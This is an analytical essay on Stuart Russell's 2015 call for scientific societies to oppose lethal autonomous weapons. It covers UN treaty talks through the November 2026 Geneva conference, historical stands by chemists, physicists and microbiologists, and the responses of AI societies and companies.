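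Walsh agreed that autonomy was hard to define and used the same example, saying fire-and-forget "sounds a lot like autonomy". He said the organisers had left the boundary open on purpose. Diplomats always bargain at the last minute, he said, and he expected them to take "a very pragmatic view" of what the word meant. He cited the ban on blinding lasers as a model, saying that no arms company sold them after it.

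Russell had told the diplomats in April that defining autonomy was straightforward. He and Walsh can both be right, because it is easy to say that a machine selects its own targets but much harder to say which of those machines a treaty should forbid. Walsh's approach made sense for a letter that needed thousands of signatures, but it left the hardest part, deciding what to ban, to governments that did not have the same weapons in mind in 2015.

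### Whether a ban could work

Vardi was also pessimistic about bans in general. Every computing technology has some military application, he wrote, and the internet itself grew out of a network that the Pentagon paid for. He doubted that AI could "get an exemption", but acknowledged that the signatories had asked for something narrower.

Evan Ackerman, a journalist at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, made a more direct attack in the week of the launch. He argued that no treaty could stop people from building armed robots, since anyone could buy a quadcopter in a toy shop. He thought it would be better to work on making the robots behave ethically, and that they might fight with fewer casualties than human soldiers.

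Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied in the same magazine in August 2015. They thought the main issue was the weapons an arms race would put on the market, above all huge numbers of cheap small robots. One person could use these to kill thousands anonymously, which someone who arms a toy could not do. They also found the case for ethical robots inconsistent. Its supporters assume that trained soldiers from law-abiding countries follow the rules of war so badly that machines would do better, but they must also assume that dictators and terrorists will follow those rules so well that they never misuse the machines.

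The second reply is strong against anyone who expects good software to solve the problem, but weaker against the worry that a ban would disarm only the countries that keep their promises. Mark Gubrud, who had also signed the letter, answered that worry by playing down the threat from weaker states and groups. He told Communications of the ACM that autonomy would not enable North Korea to defeat the United States, and dismissed talk of superweapons in the wrong hands as "James Bond cartoon fantasies". He saw the great powers' stockpiles as the threat, which fits poorly with the letter's warnings about terrorists and warlords. If Gubrud is right, a ban would achieve little unless the great powers joined it.

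### The talks up to 2025

Russell had written in the comment that the CCW might within a few years produce a treaty limiting or banning autonomous weapons, as it had with blinding lasers. If it did not, he wrote, the status quo would continue and lead inevitably to an arms race.

No treaty followed within a few years. The members created a formal group of government experts in 2016, which continued to meet every year. By 2022, Russell counted 30 countries in favour of a ban treaty. He wrote that the United States and Russia had "combined forces" to prevent any discussion of a binding treaty, and that in 2021 the United States had proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead.

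Some campaigners looked for a compromise. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of the weapons to his house, where they considered a treaty that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload. They took as a precedent the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. The treaty would ban swarms of tiny weapons but let the great powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell thought it better than nothing, but feared that it would accept the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would constantly push against the limit. Much would also depend on where the limit was set, since a minimum payload of 400 grams would still allow the Kargu-2, the Turkish drone from the Libya reports, which carries about three pounds of explosive.

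### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members, by then 128 countries, met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a review conference, which is held every few years and can give the experts new instructions. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on one. They wanted the treaty finished within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

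The most detailed account is Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and is openly disappointed. He reports that only about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline, but a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is more than three times Russell's figure for 2022, but the two numbers measure slightly different things because a binding instrument need not be a ban.

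Decisions required consensus, so the majority could not outvote anyone. On the Monday, Russia objected to the agenda, and the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the other delegations continued the talks informally to get around its veto.

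Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules as well. Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. So eleven years later, neither Germany nor Japan, the two countries Russell quoted in the comment, was asking for a binding treaty.

Løvold describes how delegations weakened the text. By Thursday evening, they had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. One proposal would have replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", which was roughly what the experts were already instructed to do. On Friday afternoon a draft appeared for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. The majority dropped that proposal, and then the idea that the result should be a protocol at all.

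At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still required states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The negotiators announced the agreement an hour later.

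Under its terms, states will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, and a group of experts will report in 2028. The instrument may be binding or optional. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries in favour of rules had softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing.

Officials and campaigners judged the result very differently. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass was either half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross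 body that is guardian of the Geneva Conventions, regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Tegmark, still campaigning eleven years after the letter, called it "an empty agreement".

The optimists can point to one real change, since the states have now agreed to produce an instrument, and the experts' previous task was only to work on elements of it. But any state can still block it in 2028 or insist that it be optional, and the governments that opposed binding rules in 2026 have given no sign of changing their minds. The campaigners' verdict is more accurate about what the campaign had asked for since 2015.

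### Treaty or arms race

Russell was therefore right that the CCW might leave things as they were, but too hopeful about how soon anyone would know. His forecast of an arms race is harder to judge. Governments are certainly competing: the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, as Stanciuc notes, and in 2022 Russell counted more than a dozen countries working on highly capable autonomous weapons. But NPR reported in November 2026 that the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza were semi-autonomous, with humans controlling them remotely for now. According to ABC News, activists say that armed forces have in a few instances used drones that can strike independently, but there has been no widespread rollout. So far this looks like a race to develop the weapons, without the mass deployment Russell feared.

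The lack of a treaty also probably did not cause the arms race. Russia and the United States opposed binding rules largely because they wanted more freedom to develop the weapons, so the competition was one reason the talks failed.

Russell expected in 2022 that the diplomacy would move to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, or outside the UN. Løvold now also recommends looking for another forum. Both routes have precedents. The General Assembly adopted the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 after a body that works by consensus had failed to agree on it, and campaigners and friendly governments produced the 1997 landmine ban outside the UN. But the test ban has not entered into force, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

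## Did the AI societies take a stand, as other scientists are said to have done?

Scientists could meet Russell's main demand without waiting for any government. He wrote that the AI and robotics communities, represented by their professional societies, were "obliged to take a position", as he said physicists, chemists and biologists had already done on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For AI researchers, he wrote, "doing nothing is a vote in favour of continued development and deployment". He proposed debates, ethics committees, position papers and members' votes, but a society could have taken all four steps and come out in favour of the weapons.

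### Where the duty might come from

Apart from the precedents, the comment gives little reason why a society should have such a duty, but other people have suggested some. When Goose spoke to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in January 2015, he pointed out that its charter commits it to promoting the "responsible use" of AI. Righetti, Pham and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an opinion column in a robotics magazine, that roboticists are the main suppliers of autonomous technology and that governments without a large technology industry need independent experts to advise them.

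Expertise is a reason for a society to give advice, which it can do without voting on a treaty. It can explain to diplomats how image recognition fails, for example. A charter that mentions responsible use doesn't settle whether autonomous weapons are irresponsible, which is what the two sides disagree about. The best reason for taking sides is that members' own work makes the weapons possible. But this reason applies much more to someone who writes tracking software than to someone who designs power grids, and a large engineering society includes both.

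Russell's claim that doing nothing is a vote for continued development depends on the same reason. Abstaining helps whichever side is ahead, and in 2015 development was ahead, so he was right about the likely effect. But people who abstain because they are undecided have not consented to anything. Societies also stay silent on thousands of other public questions, and nobody counts that silence as a vote. Silence about autonomous weapons is different only if the societies' members are helping to bring them about.

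The obvious objection is that members disagree. Vardi wrote that knowledgeable, well-meaning experts were arguing on both sides. Russell's procedure partly answers this, because organisations usually handle disagreement through debates and ballots. But the society would still be speaking on behalf of members who voted against its position.

Some people also think that a scientific society should keep to science, but Goose told AAAI that the weapons were "an issue of humanity" and that "pure science" was no excuse for avoiding the subject. Other researchers protest that they don't control how others use their inventions. In Issues in Science and Technology, Russell answered them by repeating that doing nothing is a vote in favour. A better answer is that people can have an opinion on a technology without controlling it, so a society can still make a statement, though the lack of control is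 a reason to expect less from it.

### Physicists

The physicists' most famous stand came from individuals. In 1955 Albert Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and nine others published a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. It led to the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an invited essay in Scientific American by a supporter of the campaign, compares the manifesto with the open letter of July 2015 because both were warnings from the people who knew most about a technology. The comparison is fair, but no society voted on the manifesto, so it is a precedent for the open letter and not for Stuart Russell's comment.

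Pugwash's effect on policy is hard to isolate. It gave American and Soviet scientists a way to talk privately, and it often gets some of the credit for the partial test ban of 1963. But the world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s.

### Chemists

The American Chemical Society took a position as a body, but for 45 years it was the opposite of the one Russell had in mind. In June 1925, governments meeting in Geneva agreed a protocol against using chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. In August, the society's Council adopted a resolution opposing the protocol. According to the Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925), more than a thousand members meeting in Los Angeles called the ban a menace to humanity and to the safety of the United States. They argued that giving up gas meant replacing a humane method of fighting with "the old butchery".

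The society then lobbied every senator. Hundreds of its members had served in the army's wartime gas service, which was trying to avoid being abolished. In December 1926 the State Department withdrew the protocol from the Senate without a vote. Veterans' groups had also campaigned against the protocol, and President Coolidge's administration had done little to defend it. Still, the society's part in defeating this ban is probably the clearest case of a scientific society's position helping to decide policy on a weapon.

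A scientific society can take a position that its successors regret. In 1925 the chemists met, adopted a resolution and made their view public, which is what the comment literally asks scientists to do. Their main argument, that a new technology might make war less cruel, resembles Ronald Arkin's case for autonomous weapons.

On the main question, the society followed the government. It changed its position in September 1970, after President Richard Nixon had asked the Senate to ratify the protocol. Alan Nixon (1973), the society's president, quoted the new resolution in a letter to the Senate's foreign relations committee. The resolution expressly replaced the one of August 1925.

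The administration interpreted the protocol as allowing tear gas and herbicides in war, but in 1973 the society's board voted, with one dissent, to support ratification without that exception. Price, a former president of the society, was still pressing a senator on the point in November 1974 (Price, 1974). The United States ratified the protocol two months later.

### Biologists

Russell's later essay cites a 1966 letter as the biologists' example. In it, American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. Richard Nixon came to believe that such weapons would reduce American security, and he renounced them in 1969. The precedent fits Russell's argument well because he also argues, about small autonomous weapons, that a rich country loses if mass killing becomes cheap. But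 the letter again came from individuals, and it preceded the decision by three years and a change of president.

The American Society for Microbiology found it much harder to take a stand. It had a standing committee that advised Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons laboratory in Maryland. In late 1967 the society's Northern California branch debated a resolution to replace the committee with one that would promote open discussion and help with the scientific problems of international controls. About 50 of the branch's roughly 250 members attended. A motion to send the resolution away for study tied at 19 to 19 and passed on the chairman's vote. The secretary then realised that he had forgotten to vote while counting hands, and the motion failed by 20 to 19.

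The ballot papers that the Northern California Branch of the American Society for Microbiology then mailed to its members contain much of the argument that AI researchers would have half a century later. R. L. Dimmick, who described himself as "principally a pacifist", opposed the resolution because he thought a majority had no right to commit a professional society to a moral position. He also feared the public would conclude that all microbiology was unethical because it could contribute to weapons. Another member, Bessie May, wrote that each individual must search their own soul for the answers.

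The resolution's supporters mostly avoided discussing the morality of the weapons. They objected that the army's laboratory could veto who sat on the committee, that the committee's conclusions were secret, and that a society with branches in Mexico and Brazil should not be advising one country's army.

The microbiologists could not stay neutral by doing nothing, because that left their committee working for the army. Russell made his remark about silence without pointing to any similar arrangement between an AI society and a military laboratory.

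According to *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (Vogel, 2021), a historian's dissertation on the American programme, the committee then recommended its own dissolution. Some of those in favour thought the committee too weak to be of use to Fort Detrick, others found it embarrassing, and others opposed the weapons. The society's leaders accepted the recommendation in May 1968. The agreement broke down after the president, Salvador Luria, praised the decision in a speech as an ethical stand. Those at a meeting the next day voted 172 to 58 to bring the committee back.

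Luria apologised and stopped talking about ethics. He had first promised to poll the general membership, but instead arranged a postal ballot of the society's wider Council, which upheld the dissolution. Two votes within a few months had opposite results, depending on who voted and what they thought the vote meant.

The American Society for Microbiology praised Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in February 1970, only after he had made it. By March it was lobbying defence officials on behalf of Fort Detrick's staff, many of whom were members. The dispute eased that year when the society's Council approved a statement on non-secrecy, according to *ASM and Biological Arms Control* (2016).

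Dissenting members may have achieved more than the society did. In 1968, 16 of the 20 scientists invited to speak at a Fort Detrick symposium withdrew after colleagues protested. According to Vogel, the White House review before the renunciation concluded that such protests had made the programme a political embarrassment, and that it brought little military gain.

Russell was therefore right that many physicists, chemists and biologists had spoken out, and some of them probably influenced governments. There is much less historical support for his choice of professional societies to do this. In 2022 he added the example of doctors and executions, which is a better precedent. In its code of ethics, the American Medical Association tells its members not to take part, although American states have continued to execute people.

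### What the AI societies did

One of the debates Russell asked for had already happened. AAAI, a leading society in the field, had put autonomous weapons on the programme of its January 2015 conference in Austin, Texas, four months before his comment appeared. Goose said in his speech there that more than 270 scientists had already signed a call for a ban organised by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. He asked for a statement against the weapons from an institution as well, which he thought would be "extremely influential".

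Position papers followed in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer science. In December 2015 it printed the exchange between Goose and Arkin. Vardi, its editor, believed this was the first time that computing researchers had publicly dealt with an issue this serious. The magazine later published *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a ten-point plan for banning at least some of the weapons. Russell had asked for position papers like these, but they committed only their authors, not the ACM.

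The most serious committee work came from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which has more than 400,000 members in over 160 countries. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft published for comment, has a chapter on autonomous weapons. The chapter's committee recommended that technical organisations accept that meaningful human control of weapons benefits society. It also wanted weapons to keep audit trails, so that people could establish who was responsible for an attack.

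The committee also found a loophole in professional codes of conduct. The codes typically govern how members behave but seldom what they build, so an engineer can follow every rule and still design something the society would condemn. The committee proposed extending the codes to members' choice of work, a change similar to the rule for computer scientists that Russell had suggested to Human Rights Watch in 2013. It also wanted societies to help members find out whether a project would break the laws of war.

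This was a good answer to Russell's call for ethics committees, but it was not an IEEE position. More than a hundred contributors wrote the draft, and any part of it still had to go through IEEE's formal procedures before becoming a standard.

Righetti and other roboticists wrote in March 2018 that the robotics community had "largely remained silent", and that the open letters were individual initiatives, mainly from AI researchers. Their column opened a series run by an ethics committee of IEEE's robotics society. They wanted roboticists to advise governments and set ethical norms, including on how much control people should keep.

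### The 2018 pledge

A few months later, the European Association for Artificial Intelligence, which brings together Europe's national AI societies, did take a stand by signing a pledge that the Future of Life Institute launched in July 2018. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the making, trading or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Unlike the 2015 open letter, the pledge restricted the signatories' own work. Google DeepMind and University College London also signed. By the end of the month, the pledge had more than 220 organisations and 2,800 individuals as signatories, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018).

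The European association's signature is the best example of what Russell had asked for, and the institute reported that other AI societies signed too. But a signature on behalf of an association doesn't show how its members would have voted.

### No vote by the largest societies

Russell was still asking the societies to take a stand in 2022. He wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that IEEE was developing a policy position and that he was starting to put together a task force on autonomous weapons for ACM. He planned debates, ethics committees and position papers, three of the four steps from 2015, but no longer mentioned the fourth, votes by members. He did not explain why, though he may have decided that a vote was unrealistic or that he might lose it.

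Two years later, ACM's American policy committee held a public webinar, announced in ACM's *Death by Algorithm* (2024). The advertised speakers were Arkin, a retired air force general, a retired army colonel who now directs a law programme, and the committee's vice chair, who runs a cybersecurity firm. None were from the campaign for a ban. The committee promised a discussion of the weapons' use in Ukraine and Gaza and of the relevant law, but no position from ACM.

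As of late 2026, no evidence could be found that AAAI, ACM or IEEE as a whole had adopted a position on autonomous weapons, or that their members had voted on one. IEEE may have finished its draft, or a committee may have issued a statement that attracted little attention. If either happened, it did not have the public effect Russell wanted.

The societies' reluctance is easy to understand. IEEE has members in countries that are arming against each other, and many engineers work for defence companies. The microbiologists' quarrel shows how badly a vote can divide a society. These reasons don't rebut Russell's argument, but they suggest that he underestimated how much he was asking of the societies.

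### Researchers and their employers

A survey can partly replace the missing ballots. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked whether respondents supported or opposed other researchers working on various military uses of AI. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were much less opposed to work on military logistics.

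This supports Russell's belief that most of the field was on his side. But most of the researchers invited did not reply, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The question was also about colleagues' work, not a treaty, and someone could refuse to build the weapons but still think a ban is unworkable.

By 2024 even some critics of AI weapons had stopped expecting a ban. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a paper at one of the field's main conferences, that the time for discussing full bans seemed "increasingly in the past". They thought these weapons were getting too little attention compared with the risks of superintelligent AI. They also worried that governments that depend on AI weapons may censor AI research and restrict which researchers can work together.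 They asked universities and companies to declare publicly how much military work they would accept.

Several companies had already done so. Clearpath, a Canadian robotics firm, was the first to support a ban and promise not to develop the weapons, according to Goose. Russell recounts in Issues in Science and Technology that in 2016 Roger Carr, chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, called it "fundamentally wrong" to let machines decide whether to kill and said his company would never allow it.

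Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon, but removed the promise from its published principles in February 2025. This did not formally cancel DeepMind's signature on the 2018 pledge, which is a separate and narrower commitment. Anthropic, by contrast, got into a dispute with the US Defense Department in 2026 because it would not allow its Claude models to be used in fully autonomous weapons.

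These decisions probably matter more in practice than a vote by AAAI or ACM would, because a company can refuse a contract or stop a project, while a society can at most give its members its opinion of such work. But a company can also drop its promise without consulting the researchers who do the work.
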